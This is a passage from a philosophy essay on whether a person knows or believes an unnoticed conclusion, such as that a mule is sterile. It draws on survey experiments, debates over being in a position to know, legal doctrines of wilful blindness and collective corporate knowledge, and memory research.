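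The results were less consistent when people were asked whether the character *thinks* the claim is true. The answers for Ben, Juliet and Jamie were about as low as for "believes", but 77 per cent said that Kate thinks Elizabeth died in 1603, about twice as many as said that she believes it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that some people took "think" to mean "guess" or "suspect". But when Buckwalter and colleagues later described a slacker called Sloan who picks the right answer at random in an astronomy exam, only 28 per cent said that "at least on some level" he thinks it is correct. People evidently don't count every guess as thinking, so many may have been crediting Kate with something much closer to belief.

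### Asking about belief in another way

Nobody in Madison answered both questions about the same story, so we cannot tell from the figures how many people would attribute knowledge and deny belief. Rose and Schaffer, who defend the belief requirement, put both questions about Kate to the same people. Just over half said that she knew the date but did not believe it. The result was about the same when the questions were about what Kate "actually" knew and believed, so people were not just reporting how things seemed to Kate.

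Rose and Schaffer think that the people who said Kate lacked the belief were considering the wrong kind of belief. The stories about Kate and Jamie focus on how they feel, which draws attention to occurrent belief, and Kate has no occurrent belief that Elizabeth died in 1603. But they argue that knowledge requires only dispositional belief, which they define as information available to the mind, and which a sleeping person can have.

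Rose and Schaffer argue that Kate still has the dispositional belief, even though she failed to come up with the date on the exam. They compare her to a fragile glass in careful packaging. The glass doesn't break when someone strikes it, but it is still fragile, because the packaging only masks its fragility. In the same way, they say, Kate's panic masks her belief. Their other two reasons for attributing the belief to her are that the date is still in her memory and that it guides her answer when she "guesses".

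They then tried three ways to get people to think of dispositional belief. In the first, they asked whether Kate still believed the date, and explained in brackets that this meant she "still held the information in her mind", whether or not she could get at it. In the second, they kept the plain word "believe" but added Dave, a classmate who had studied with Kate and was now sleeping through the exam, and asked about him first. In the third, they asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" the date. The table shows how many of the people who said Kate knew the date also said she believed it.

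| Question about belief | Also attributed belief to Kate |
|---|---|
| Plain "believe" | 36% |
| "Still held the information in her mind" | 76% |
| Plain "believe", after a question about sleeping Dave | 72% |
| "Disposed to believe" | 69% |

The figure for Jamie's case fell in the same way, from 78 per cent under the first wording to 69 per cent when the story included a friend asleep on the couch.

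The three methods are not equally good evidence. The first more or less defines holding the information as believing it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel agree that Kate holds the information and doubt only that this is enough for belief, so they could answer yes without changing their minds. The third concerns a disposition to believe, which on Audi's distinction is not yet a belief. The story with Dave is more persuasive because it leaves the question about Kate unchanged. Of those who read it, 83 per cent said that Dave believed the date in his sleep, and most of them presumably saw no reason to treat Kate differently. Even so, roughly a fifth of the people in these studies attributed knowledge without belief.

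Rose and Schaffer treat Juliet separately because her conflict with herself is permanent, and nothing is temporarily hiding a belief. They suspected that people attributed knowledge to her out of a wish to blame her, so they replaced her prejudice with absent-mindedness. The new Juliet thinks all day that it is Saturday but goes to work and teaches her Wednesday class. Responses to this version were divided, and the most common, from 37 per cent, was that she neither knew nor believed that it was Wednesday. The comparison is hard to interpret because the two cases differ in more than moral tone. The first Juliet sincerely affirms a truth for which she has excellent evidence, while the second sincerely affirms a falsehood that her broken phone supports.

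### A dog, God and a student of physics

If Kate's panic explains people's answers about her, we would expect them not to separate knowledge from belief when nothing interferes with recall. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (Murray, Sytsma and Livengood 2013) reports four relevant studies, about a cash register, a border collie called Cassie, God, and a student called Karen.

Cassie barks four times when someone asks her what two and two make. Buckwalter and colleagues report that 28 per cent of people said she knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but does not believe it. Of those who said she knows it, 53 per cent did not say she believes it. In the study about God, 73 per cent said he believes that 2 + 2 = 4. In another story, Karen's parents taught her at home that the earth is at the centre of the universe, and she still holds that it does not go round the sun. Her physics course teaches that it does,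 and she marks this as "true" in the exam. Of those who read her story, 46 per cent said she knows the earth goes round the sun but does not believe it. Only 15 per cent of those who said she knows it also said she believes it.

Murray and colleagues conclude that belief requires mental assent and knowledge does not. According to Gruber, they think a person can meet the requirement for belief by assenting now, by having assented in the past without taking it back, or by being disposed to assent. Sleeping people can therefore have beliefs, but Karen, a physics student, does not believe what her teacher says because she has never accepted it.

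Buckwalter and colleagues reply by distinguishing *thin* belief, which is just representing and storing something as true, from *thick* belief, which also involves something like endorsing it, caring about it or acting on it. They hold that knowledge requires only thin belief. When they retold Karen's story, 11 per cent said that she believes the earth goes round the sun, but 66 per cent of another group said that "at least on some level" she thinks so. The share attributing knowledge without belief fell from 37 to 12 per cent for Karen and from 16 to 8 per cent for Cassie.

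The phrase "at least on some level" may explain much of the result, because it makes people more willing to apply other verbs too. In Karen's story, 47 per cent said without qualification that she knows the earth goes round the sun, but 80 per cent of a further group said that she knows it "at least on some level". It is also doubtful that Karen stores the claim *as true*, since she may have stored only the fact that her teachers count it as the right answer, as an atheist might who gets full marks in a theology exam. If so, the people who said that she knows it were too generous, and attributing a thin belief to her as well does not correct their mistake.

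### What surveys of usage can settle

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel aimed only to show that philosophers need to argue for the belief requirement. Philosophers had defended it by saying that it was obvious and that nobody had found a convincing exception. If about half of the people who read Kate's story describe her as an exception, the requirement is not obvious to everyone. The surveys do establish that it needs an argument, and Buckwalter and colleagues accept this, although they defend a version of the requirement.

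Drawing a conclusion about knowledge itself from the way people talk is harder. In earlier studies cited by Buckwalter and colleagues, some 10 to 20 per cent of people were willing to say that someone knew a falsehood. Almost no philosophers conclude from this that knowledge can be false. These people may have been speaking loosely, or from the point of view of the person in the story. A similar-sized minority who attribute knowledge without belief may be doing the same, but that would not account for the half who did so in Kate's case.

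The word "believe" is also ambiguous. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that "I believe that" can express strong, faith-like conviction or mark the speaker as uncertain, and neither use is the same as the mental state of belief. Two people may therefore agree entirely about Kate's mind and still disagree about whether she believes the date, because one is thinking of conviction and says she doesn't, while the other is thinking only of what she has in memory and says she does. The Madison figures also come from groups of 30 people at one American university, and in a group that size, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

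### Knowing as a capacity

Critics of the belief requirement also need to say what knowledge is if it is not a kind of belief. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel take their answer from Gilbert Ryle, who says in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that "know" and "believe" both describe dispositions, but of very different sorts. "Know" is a capacity verb, which we use for people who can "get things right", while "believe" is a tendency verb that does not suggest success.

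People often have a capacity without the matching tendency. Someone may be able to juggle six balls although she drops them on most attempts. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel think that Ben similarly has the capacity to recall that the bridge is closed, although he tends to forget it while driving. Juliet can act on what she has learned about athletes but seldom does. On this account, a person knows something if she has stored the information and can use it to guide her actions. To believe it, she must also use it fairly consistently. Since consistency comes in degrees, there should be cases where a person clearly knows something but it is unclear whether she believes it.

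The account has trouble with some of the results. Rose and Schaffer object that all five characters have the capacity and lack the steady tendency, yet only three of the stories produced a clear gap between knowledge and belief. Murray and colleagues say that it does not explain their findings either. God does not have lapses of attention, and Cassie barks the right number every time, so a missing tendency cannot be why people hesitate to say that God and Cassie believe the sums.

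Whether the man with the mule knows that the animal is sterile depends on which capacity knowledge requires. He cannot recall that this animal is sterile, since he has never learned it, but he can work it out. If being able to work something out is enough for knowledge, he knows that the animal is sterile, and his mistake is no objection, just as dropping a ball does not show that a juggler cannot juggle. But then Cynthia already knows whether her library card number is divisible by 3, and Cedric, the brilliant logician, already knows theorems that he has never tried to prove. We could count only what a person could work out easily, but then we would again have to say how easy is easy enough.

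Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel speak of information that a person has "stored somewhere", which suggests the narrower capacity. Bernard Williams imagined a machine that shows why the difference matters. As Gruber describes it, the machine gathers evidence, draws conclusions and prints them. Williams thought its states were too impoverished to be beliefs like ours, partly because it could not choose to print something insincere, but he was willing to say that it "knows" the train and bus timetables, meaning that it has the information. Now suppose that it has stored when a train arrives and when a bus leaves, but has never compared the two times. That information is enough to tell whether a passenger will catch the bus. Whether the machine has the information *that* she will catch it is the same question as the one about the mule, and replacing "believes" with "has the information" does not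 answer it.

### Learning the answer and learning only the evidence

Stories about knowledge without belief therefore bear on the mule case only if the character had the evidence for a conclusion but had not yet drawn it. Kate had memorised the date, Jean had picked it up somewhere, and Karen had learned her fact in a physics class. Juliet had read that athletes do as well as other students, checked this against her records, and says so openly. In all four cases, people were asked whether the character knew something that the character had already learned. Something had later stopped the characters from recalling it, accepting it or living by it.

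Jamie's case is a little different because she may never have put into words that only water would come out of her friend's tap. But she has turned on taps expecting water all her life, so she is more like the farmer who leaves Bess with the stallion than the man who expects a foal. She had no conclusion left to draw, and she shouted because she was frightened.

Tim looks more promising, since he has a lot of evidence for a conclusion that he sincerely denies. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel say that his knowledge comes from inference to the best explanation. But his wife also told him about the affair, and he behaves like someone who has drawn the conclusion and cannot face it. He worries when she is late, and he keeps pushing away the thought that she has a lover. The man with the mule has no such thoughts. If Tim had noticed the late evenings and the restaurant bills, but had never been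 told anything and never felt uneasy, we would more naturally say that he ought to have known than that he knew.

Ben is the closest to Aristotle's man, because only inattention keeps him from using what he knows, not panic, self-deception or attachment to what his parents taught him. But survey participants were asked whether Ben knows that the bridge is closed, which he had been told by email. His knowledge of the closure corresponds to the man's knowledge that mules are sterile, which nobody disputes.

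To get a question like Aristotle's, we would have to ask whether Ben knows that he is now driving towards a closed bridge. This follows from the facts that the bridge on his usual route is closed and that he is on that route. He could state either fact if a passenger asked, but he has not put them together since he passed Russell Street. It would be natural to say that he hasn't realised this, and odd to say that he knows it. Nobody asked the people in Madison that question, so the fact that 67 per cent of them attributed knowledge to Ben does not support the claim that a person knows what he has failed to infer.

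Rose and Schaffer's defence of the belief requirement does not apply to this case either. Panic masks Kate's belief about the date, which is in her memory and guides what she writes. The swollen belly does not mask a belief that the animal is sterile, because the man has no such information about this animal in memory, and the opposite belief guides everything he does about the foal. Kate will remember the date once she calms down, but the man would still have to infer that the animal is sterile even if he stopped looking at the belly.

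Only Ambardekar describes someone who has the evidence without ever having learned the answer. Saraswati is sitting the same history exam, but her textbooks never gave the year of Elizabeth's death. One said that the queen died in the year the "Father of New France" sailed to Canada. Another said that Samuel de Champlain sailed there a year before the Treaty of London of 1604. Saraswati remembers that a statue of Champlain in Quebec has the word "Père" on it, and it occurs to her that he may be the Father of New France, in which case Elizabeth died in 1603. She sees that this follows, but she is cautious and suspends judgment. With a minute left, she writes "1603". After the exam she borrows every library book on the period, finds that they all agree, and finally accepts the date.

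Ambardekar argues that she already knew it in the exam, because she had just enough evidence, but did not fully believe it, because she cared more about avoiding error than about gaining a truth. The first claim is doubtful, because one word on a statue is weak evidence for identifying Champlain, and her trip to the library looks like an attempt to find out something she did not yet know.

Even if Saraswati did know, and was therefore a real exception to the belief requirement, her case would not show that the man with the mule knows. She considered her premises together, saw what followed and wrote her answer because of it. Ambardekar argues that she meets a version of the basing requirement, since her reasoning produced her answer. A defender of the strict view could therefore give up the belief requirement but still require a person to have reached the conclusion, either by reasoning or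 by learning it from someone else, and the man has done neither.

The capacity account does apply to his premises. On Schwitzgebel's view, the man believes a little less fully that every mule is sterile because he fails to reason from that belief. If knowing is a capacity, this failure does not reduce his knowledge, since he can still say at any time that mules are sterile and explain why a breeder should not buy one. When no foal arrives, he cannot excuse his mistake by saying that he did not know mules are sterile.

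## The view that being able to know is a separate status with its own responsibilities

When no foal arrives, a neighbour might tell the man, "You should have known." This implies that the man did not know, as the strict view holds, but the neighbour is also criticising him. The same criticism would be unfair to a visitor who had mistaken the animal for a horse. On the fifth view, the neighbour is right. The man neither knows nor believes that the animal is sterile, but he is in a position to know it, and this affects what we can blame him for.

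### What it takes to be in a position to know

The standard account comes from Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), which Heylen quotes and discusses in *Being in a position to know and closure*. A person in a position to know something need not know it yet, but she must be more than physically and psychologically capable of knowing it. There must be no obstacle in her way, and if she does what she is in a position to do to settle the question, she will know. Williamson calls such a fact "open to one's view", although she may not have noticed it.

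Someone standing outside a locked cellar is capable of knowing what is in it, but she is not in a position to know while the key is lost. The man with the mule has both premises and can follow a short argument, but his conviction that the animal is pregnant may keep him from being in a position to know that it isn't. It does so only if he would rather deny that the animal is a mule than give up that conviction.

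Heylen mentions a distinction from Declan Smithies that helps with people like Ron, who could not believe that there was any country the United States ought not to invade. Ron is in an *epistemic* position to know that the United States ought not to invade Iran, because his justification is good enough for knowledge, but he is not in a *doxastic* position to know it, because he cannot form the belief. Aristotle's man is in both positions if he would change his mind after considering his premises.

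The account leaves open which facts determine whether someone is in a position to know something, and philosophers have not agreed on an answer. In *Epistemic cans*, Albert is sitting at home, awake and of sound mind, while it rains outside. He is surely in a position to know that it is raining if he only has to turn his head towards the window, but it is harder to say if he would have to get dressed and go out. *On being in a position to know* adds that a person cannot do everything at once. For example, an owner cannot watch her mule all night and also spend the night fetching a vet. The paper therefore ties the status to what a person has the opportunity to learn by doing the best she can to settle the question.

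### Whether the status passes from premises to conclusion

The man knows his premises, so he is in a position to know them. To conclude that he is also in a position to know that the animal is sterile, we seem to need a closure principle. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2022), in *Being in a position to know*, explain why one is tempting. A person who knows that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, might die or get distracted before she puts the two together. She would then never know that *q*, but it seems that she was in a position to know it. This suggests the following principle:

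If S is in a position to know that *p*, and in a position to know that if *p* then *q*, then S is in a position to know that *q*.

Heylen argues that the principle is false. He first shows that it would allow a person to combine any two claims she is in a position to know, since the truth that *p* and *q* together imply "*p* and *q*" is an easy one. He then supposes that the number of books in his office is even, though he has never counted them. The argument runs as follows:

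1. He is in a position to know that the number is even, because he could get up and count.
2. He is in a position to know that he does not know this, because he knows that he has never counted.
3. By the principle, he is in a position to know that the number is even *and* that he does not know that it is.
4. He can be in a position to know this only if it is possible for him to know it.
5. But to know it he would have to know that the number is even, and then it would be false that he does not know that.

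Counting the books would give him one piece of knowledge and make the other impossible. Rosenkranz (2016), in *Being in a Position to Know and Closure*, a reply to Heylen, discusses a similar example, a fleeting truth so uninteresting that nobody ever learns it. Likewise, the man with the mule could find out that it is sterile, or find out, by asking himself what he thinks, that he does not know this, but he could not know both at once.

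Each of these examples pairs a claim about somebody's ignorance with another claim, and learning the second would make the first false. The man's premises are only about mules, and both remain true after he draws his conclusion. So he may still be in a position to know that the animal is sterile, but we cannot show this by appealing to a principle that holds for every inference.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that if someone does not know that everything is as it actually is, she could not have known it. The claim is trivially true, but it would have been false if anything had been different, because "actually" refers to the way things are in our world. If someone who does not know the claim had known it, the world would have differed in at least that respect. The claim would then have been false, so she could not have known it.

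Suppose that people are in a position to know every logical truth, and that the closure principle holds. The man would then be in a position to know the logical truth that if the animal is sterile, then it is sterile and everything is as it actually is. If he is also in a position to know that the animal is sterile, he must be in a position to know the conjunction. But he can know the conjunction only if he knows it already, and anyone who knows a conjunction presumably knows both parts. The man would therefore be in a position to know that the animal is sterile only if he already knew it, and being in a position to know would no longer be a separate status from knowing.

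Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne keep the status and give up both suppositions. They think that "in a position to know" means roughly "can know", and people can often do either of two things but not both. In ordinary English, a person can also be in a position to know something false. Even when neither of them is thumping the table, either could thump it and know that he was doing so. Philosophers usually stipulate that a person can be in a position to know only truths. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne allow this, but warn that a term used without a clear logic may become too vague to be interesting.

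### One step and a thousand steps

The closure principle also doesn't account for how long reasoning takes. Suppose a technician knows that the first switch in a row of 1,001 is on. He has also memorized whether each later switch is set the same way as the one before it. He can work out the setting of the second switch in one step, but he needs a thousand steps for the last.

By the principle, since he is in a position to know how the second switch is set, he is also in a position to know about the third, and so on to the end of the row. Yet at five seconds a step, the whole deduction would take him nearly an hour and a half. If he gets each step right 99.8 per cent of the time, he has only about a 14 per cent chance of finishing without a slip. (Two slips would cancel out, but then he would be right by luck.)

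It is reasonable to say that he is in a position to know how the last switch is set if he has a free afternoon and a pencil to check his work, but he is not if he has ten seconds to decide whether to touch a wire connected to it. So when we say someone is in a position to know, we need to specify by when and with what help. The theory of tacit belief ran into trouble over how quick an inference must be, because no particular speed seemed to matter. For responsibility, the natural limit is the time by which the person has to act. The man with the mule needed one step and could have taken it at any point before he prepared the stall.

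### What a person should have known

Nobody would blame Heylen for not knowing whether he has an even number of books. Willard-Kyle (2021), in *Surprising Suspensions*, even argues that people should sometimes keep inquiring in ignorance when they are already in a position to know the answer. So the neighbour who says "You should have known" must mean more than that the man could have known.

Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, explains the extra element by what other people are entitled to expect. On his account, a person should have known something if:

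- someone else has, or would have, legitimate expectations about what she knows or how responsibly she has inquired;
- she would have to know the thing in question to meet those expectations;
- she does not know it.

Some of these expectations come with a role in a legitimate social practice, such as being a doctor. Others come from the moral and intellectual standards we hold everyone to. Goldberg claims, more controversially, that sometimes a person should have known something even though her evidence didn't put her in a position to know it. A doctor who has stopped reading medical journals may have no evidence that a drug is dangerous, but her patients may still be entitled to expect her to know.

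The doctor should have known something she was not in a position to know, whereas nobody expects Heylen to know what he is in a position to know. The man with the mule is in a position to know that the animal is sterile, and whether he *should* have known depends on who was relying on him. If he has promised to sell the foal to his neighbour, the neighbour may expect him to have noticed that a mule will not have a foal. If his mistake affects nobody else, he has only fallen short of general standards of careful thought.

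Goldberg thinks a person who should have known can still be blameless. If the doctor's journals were lost in the post, we might excuse her, though her patients were still entitled to expect her to know. He also rejects the objection that nobody can be required to do what she cannot. In his view, "should have known" often reflects what others may rightly expect, and such expectations can remain legitimate when a person cannot meet them.

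Critics doubt that expectations can fully explain what a person should have known. Benton, in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, describes Professor X, who always returns her referee reports to journals within a week. Editors who know this reasonably expect her next report within a week, but she breaks no rule by taking longer. Goldberg means expectations that people are entitled to hold others to, not mere predictions, but he then has to say which social practices create them. *Evidence you should have had and resistance* objects that he lets problematic social norms affect what people epistemically ought to believe. The worry also applies to norms that are too lax. In a village where nobody expected owners to think about their animals, the man with the mule would still have overlooked something obvious.

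### Whether unused evidence can undermine a belief

The man believes the animal is pregnant because its belly is swollen, which would be a fair reason if it were a mare. If the reason is good enough here too, his belief is justified but false, and we could criticise him only for failing to think further.

Some epistemologists hold that a belief can lose its justification because of something missing from the believer's mind. They call this normative defeat. According to *Against normative defeat*, the missing thing may be evidence the believer should have had, or a belief or doubt she should have had in light of her evidence. The man with the mule has the relevant evidence but lacks the doubt.

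Benton discusses cases of missing evidence. Suppose a buyer sees an animal's belly, which makes it 80 per cent likely that the animal is pregnant. She should have read the sale papers in her pocket, but she hasn't. They describe the animal as a mule, which would reduce the probability to 1 per cent. Under Goldberg's "epistemic ceiling principle", her belief that the animal is pregnant can be no more justified than it is on the evidence she has, and no more justified than it would be if she had read the papers and responded rationally.

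Benton objects that the buyer's justification ought to fall when she reads the papers. But the principle implies that the unread papers had already lowered it, so reading them apparently makes no difference. Goldberg could reply that the unread papers lowered it only partly, but he would then have to say how far. He could also deny that we should measure justification by probability.

Benton also argues that unread evidence sometimes has no effect. Suppose you are sitting in a pub with Blake when a friend texts you that Blake is at the park. You know the text is about Blake's whereabouts, but you have not read it. There may be a sense in which you should have this evidence, but you still know that Blake is at the pub. If your only evidence were a note from Blake saying he was on his way to the pub, the unread text might well undermine your belief. So whether unread evidence undermines a belief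 can depend on whether the person already knows that the belief is true. Benton concludes that normative defeat is unlikely to explain why people lack knowledge, because we may first have to settle whether they have it.

Those who reject normative defeat can still criticise the buyer for how she inquired. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* keeps the view that justification depends only on the evidence a person has, and adds a separate account of "robust justification" to handle irresponsible inquiry.

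Benton's objections are convincing about the buyer but less so about the man with the mule. When she reads the papers, she can truthfully say that she had good reason to think the animal was pregnant until then. When he puts his premises together, he would be more likely to say that he never had good reason to think so. He has learned nothing new about the animal, and what he already knew ruled out a pregnancy. We can therefore call his belief unjustified without supposing that evidence he lacks affects it.

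But a person's unused evidence cannot always undermine what he believes. Suppose a reliable electrician tells the technician that the last switch is on, while the settings the technician has memorised imply that it is off. He has no reason to suspect a conflict, and it would take him over an hour to find one. If he believes the electrician, his belief seems reasonable. The man with the mule, by contrast, needed only one step to discover his mistake. The most plausible rule is that evidence a person has undermines his belief if he could easily have seen that it did.

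### Where the law draws the lines

Courts distinguish *actual knowledge* of a fact, which is awareness of it, from *constructive knowledge* and *wilful blindness*. A person has constructive knowledge if a court treats him as knowing a fact because he ought to have discovered it. A person is wilfully blind if he strongly suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it.

The US Supreme Court considered wilful blindness in a patent case about deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had an American patent on a fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong that had no American patent marking and copied everything but its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him whose design it had copied. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha sold its fryers to American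 companies, which resold them. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing those companies to infringe its patent.

In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.*, Justice Alito (2011) wrote for the Court that Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent. "Deliberate indifference" to a known risk was not enough, but wilful blindness was. Wilful blindness required the defendant to believe that there was a high probability that a fact existed and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court found enough evidence of both. Pentalpha's president held many American patents, and Alito could see no reason for withholding information from its lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

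Alito distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence. The table applies his distinctions to an owner who sells a mule as pregnant.

| State of mind | What it requires | The owner of the mule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Being aware of the fact | Has concluded that it is sterile |
| Wilful blindness | Believing the fact highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation | Thinks it is probably sterile and sends the vet away |
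| Recklessness | Knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk | Realises that it may be sterile but sells it without checking |
| Negligence | Failing to know of a risk that one should have known of | Has never put the two facts together |

Aristotle's man is at worst negligent. He cannot be wilfully blind, because it has not occurred to him that the animal might be sterile, so he cannot be deliberately avoiding finding out.

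Alito reports two reasons for punishing the wilfully blind like people who know. The first is that they are just as culpable, and the second is that they in effect do know. The first reason would justify equal punishment even if they lacked knowledge. The second is harder to defend, and Alito writes only that such a defendant "can almost be said to have actually known". Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented because he thought wilful blindness could not replace the knowledge the statute required.

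### The bank whose employees each knew a part

An organisation can have all the information it needs without any one person having it all. The leading American case concerns James McDonough, a regular customer at a Boston bank. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash transactions above that amount within fifteen days. This bank reported none of McDonough's until May 1985, after a grand jury subpoenaed it. Prosecutors charged it with wilfully failing to file the reports, as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

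The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever any of its employees knew from their work, and that its knowledge was the sum of what all of them knew. If one employee knew one facet of the reporting requirement, another knew a second and another a third, then "the bank knows them all". The bank was therefore "deemed" to know of the requirement even if each employee knew only a part of it.

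The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers accused of aiding the offence. The bank appealed, arguing that the instruction would let a jury convict a company merely for poor internal communications. Judge Bownes (1987) upheld the convictions for the court of appeals in *United States v. Bank of New England*. He called the instruction "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide up the knowledge needed for a task. Quoting an earlier decision, he added that a company cannot plead innocence by arguing that each employee had only part of the information and so none grasped its significance.

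The jury also had to find that the bank had acted wilfully, either because an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or because the bank had been "flagrantly indifferent" to its obligations. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that she knew the withdrawals were reportable because one of the head tellers had told her, and that this head teller once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury may therefore have convicted the bank because of what individual employees knew, without adding their knowledge together.

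The case is also less like Aristotle's because the judge's instruction combined parts of a rule, and anyone who knows every part of a rule has little left to infer. A closer parallel to Aristotle's case would be a farm where one worker knows that mules are sterile and another knows that the new animal is a mule, but the two have never discussed it.

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) was in much the same situation as that farm. It advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials and had promised that it had no conflicts of interest. It also had business relationships with companies involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false claims for payment. The trial judge told the jurors to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". They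 found SAIC liable, and it owed about $6.5 million under the Act in tripled damages and penalties.

The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010) set aside that part of the judgment. The court pointed out that the instruction let jurors find that SAIC had acted knowingly even if they thought the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts and nobody there knew of both the contract and the conflicting relationships. The court called this "loose constructive knowledge". The Act covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not ordinary negligence. A company that organized itself to avoid learning about conflicts could still be liable for deliberate ignorance or recklessness.

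The D.C. Circuit had expressed similar doubts. In a 1996 case against Air France, it held that employees' separate acts of negligence could not add up to a wrongful intention by the company. In a 2009 case against Philip Morris, it doubted that a company intends to defraud people just because its public statements contradict what its employees collectively know. It also quoted a 2003 case in which the Fourth Circuit criticized proving knowledge by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge".

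The government had relied on the Bank of New England case. The D.C. Circuit replied that the bank's guilt had depended on the wrongful intent of particular employees. That is not quite accurate, since the jury could also have convicted the bank for flagrant indifference as an organisation. Either way, the jury had to find some wrongdoing beyond different employees knowing different things.

Under the collective instruction, the law held the bank responsible as if it had knowledge. The trial judge said the bank was "deemed" to know, and Bownes's main defense of this was that companies should not escape their duties by dividing information among employees. That is a good reason to hold a company responsible, but it does not show that anyone has drawn the conclusion. The evidence of actual knowledge came from the tellers, at least one of whom testified that she had understood the withdrawals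 were reportable.

A court could treat the man with the mule in the same way. Suppose he sold the animal as pregnant. If the law applied to sellers who "knew or should have known" that their claim was false, he could be liable to the buyer. If it applied only to sellers who knew or were wilfully blind, he would have a defence, because he honestly thought the mule was pregnant.

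## What divides the views and what experiments on people show

Each of the five views requires an answer to what the man believed about the mule, though a court can decide whether he owes his buyer money without one. Most of the disagreement among the views comes from three questions: whether a conclusion that nobody has drawn can perform any of the functions of a belief, whether the effort an inference takes can mark where belief ends, and whether knowledge is a state or an ability.

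### Three points of disagreement

The farmer who keeps Bess in the field with the stallion shows all the signs of believing that Bess cannot foal. Defenders of tacit belief say the farmer has this belief whether or not she ever drew the conclusion. On the strict view, if the conclusion guides her, she must have drawn it without noticing. So the two sides can agree about everything the farmer does and still disagree about whether she must first have drawn the conclusion.

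Effort matters most to philosophers who say that we already believe whatever follows easily from what we have stored, since they have to say what counts as easy. On the strict view, we don't believe a conclusion until we draw it, whether it is one step away or a thousand, so the view needs no such limit. Philosophers who talk about being in a position to know also consider effort, but they use it to decide what we can expect a person to work out in the time she has.

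If knowledge is a state, someone who has the evidence but hasn't drawn the inference must already be in that state to know the conclusion, and we can ask what put him in it. If knowledge is an ability, we have to say whether it is the ability to recall a fact or to work one out. Surveys show how people use "know" and "believe", but not which of these abilities is knowledge.

The table compares the views on four cases: the mule, the fact that Cynthia's library card number is greater than a million, the exam answer Kate took for a guess, and the two prime factors of Cynthia's number. Some entries state what a view implies about a case its defenders have not discussed.

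| View | The mule is sterile | The number exceeds a million | Elizabeth died in 1603 | The two prime factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No belief without inference | Neither believed nor known | Believed once inferred | Known if Kate still believes it | Neither believed nor known |
| Obvious conclusions are believed | Believed on the core account, not on the dispositional one | Believed | Believed on the core account, unclear on the dispositional one | Not believed |
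| Fragmentation | Not believed while the premises stay apart | Believed | Available for some tasks only | Believed on the possible-worlds version |
| Knowledge without belief | Known only if working it out counts | Known, at least if working it out counts | Known but not believed | Known only if very slow working out counts |
| In a position to know | Not known, but within reach | Known or within reach | Known or within reach | Within reach only with days of arithmetic |

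All five views are compatible with Cynthia believing that her number is greater than a million, so her case does not help us choose between them. The mule and exam cases are more useful, and they involve different failures. Kate, in the exam case, had learned the date but could not vouch for it, while the man in the mule case never drew the conclusion. Psychologists have studied both kinds of failure.

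### Words that people have stored but cannot recall

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested 948 high-school students in the Toronto area and analysed the 929 complete sets of answers. The students heard a recorded list of 12, 24 or 48 words once. The name of a category came before each word or small group of words, as in "weapons—bomb, cannon", and the students knew they did not have to remember the category names. Half the students in each class then wrote down the words they could remember on blank lines, while the other half did so in booklets with the category names printed in them.

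Both halves of a class had heard the same words under the same conditions before they opened the booklets, so they should have stored about the same amount. But the students given the category names recalled more words from each of the nine lists, and the difference was significant for eight of them. The difference was largest when each of 48 words had its own category, where students with the names recalled about 35 words on average and students without them about 16. When the students without the names received them for another attempt, they also recalled more.

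Some of these answers could have been lucky guesses, since "theft" is a natural thing to write next to "crimes". Tulving and Pearlstone checked this against norms for the words people produce when they hear a category name. An average word on the lists had a 5 to 8 per cent chance of being produced. Someone who had forgotten the whole 48-word list and guessed once for every category would therefore get fewer than four words right, while the category names raised recall by about 20 words.

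These results support the ordinary idea of a standing belief, since a person can retain something she cannot produce when asked. They also support Elga and Rayo's claim that we should say which questions a person can answer with her information. However, access can change even when the question does not. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which Tulving had people study a list and then recall it three times in a row. Only about half the words were recalled on all three tests. If we explained each lapse by putting the word in a different fragment, the fragments would change from one minute to the next, as Norby complained.

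Even when shown the right answer, people sometimes fail to recognise it. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 word pairs until they had twice gone through the whole list without a mistake. He then showed them the second word of each pair and asked whether they recognised it. They missed about a tenth of these words, although they had just been recalling them when given the first word of the pair. Kate's feeling that she is guessing is therefore weak evidence that she has forgotten the date. Rose and Schaffer disagreed with Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel about whether having the date in memory amounts to *believing* it, and we cannot settle that disagreement with a memory test.

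We also can't learn much about the mule case from the word lists, because the students had heard every word they later recalled, whereas nobody had told the man that this mule was sterile.

### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, came closer to the man's difficulty by giving people a problem and, separately, a story that could help them solve it. The problem, which they took from the psychologist Karl Duncker, is about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. A doctor has rays that will destroy the tumour if they reach it at high intensity, but at that intensity they will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. Weaker rays will harm neither the tissue nor the tumour.

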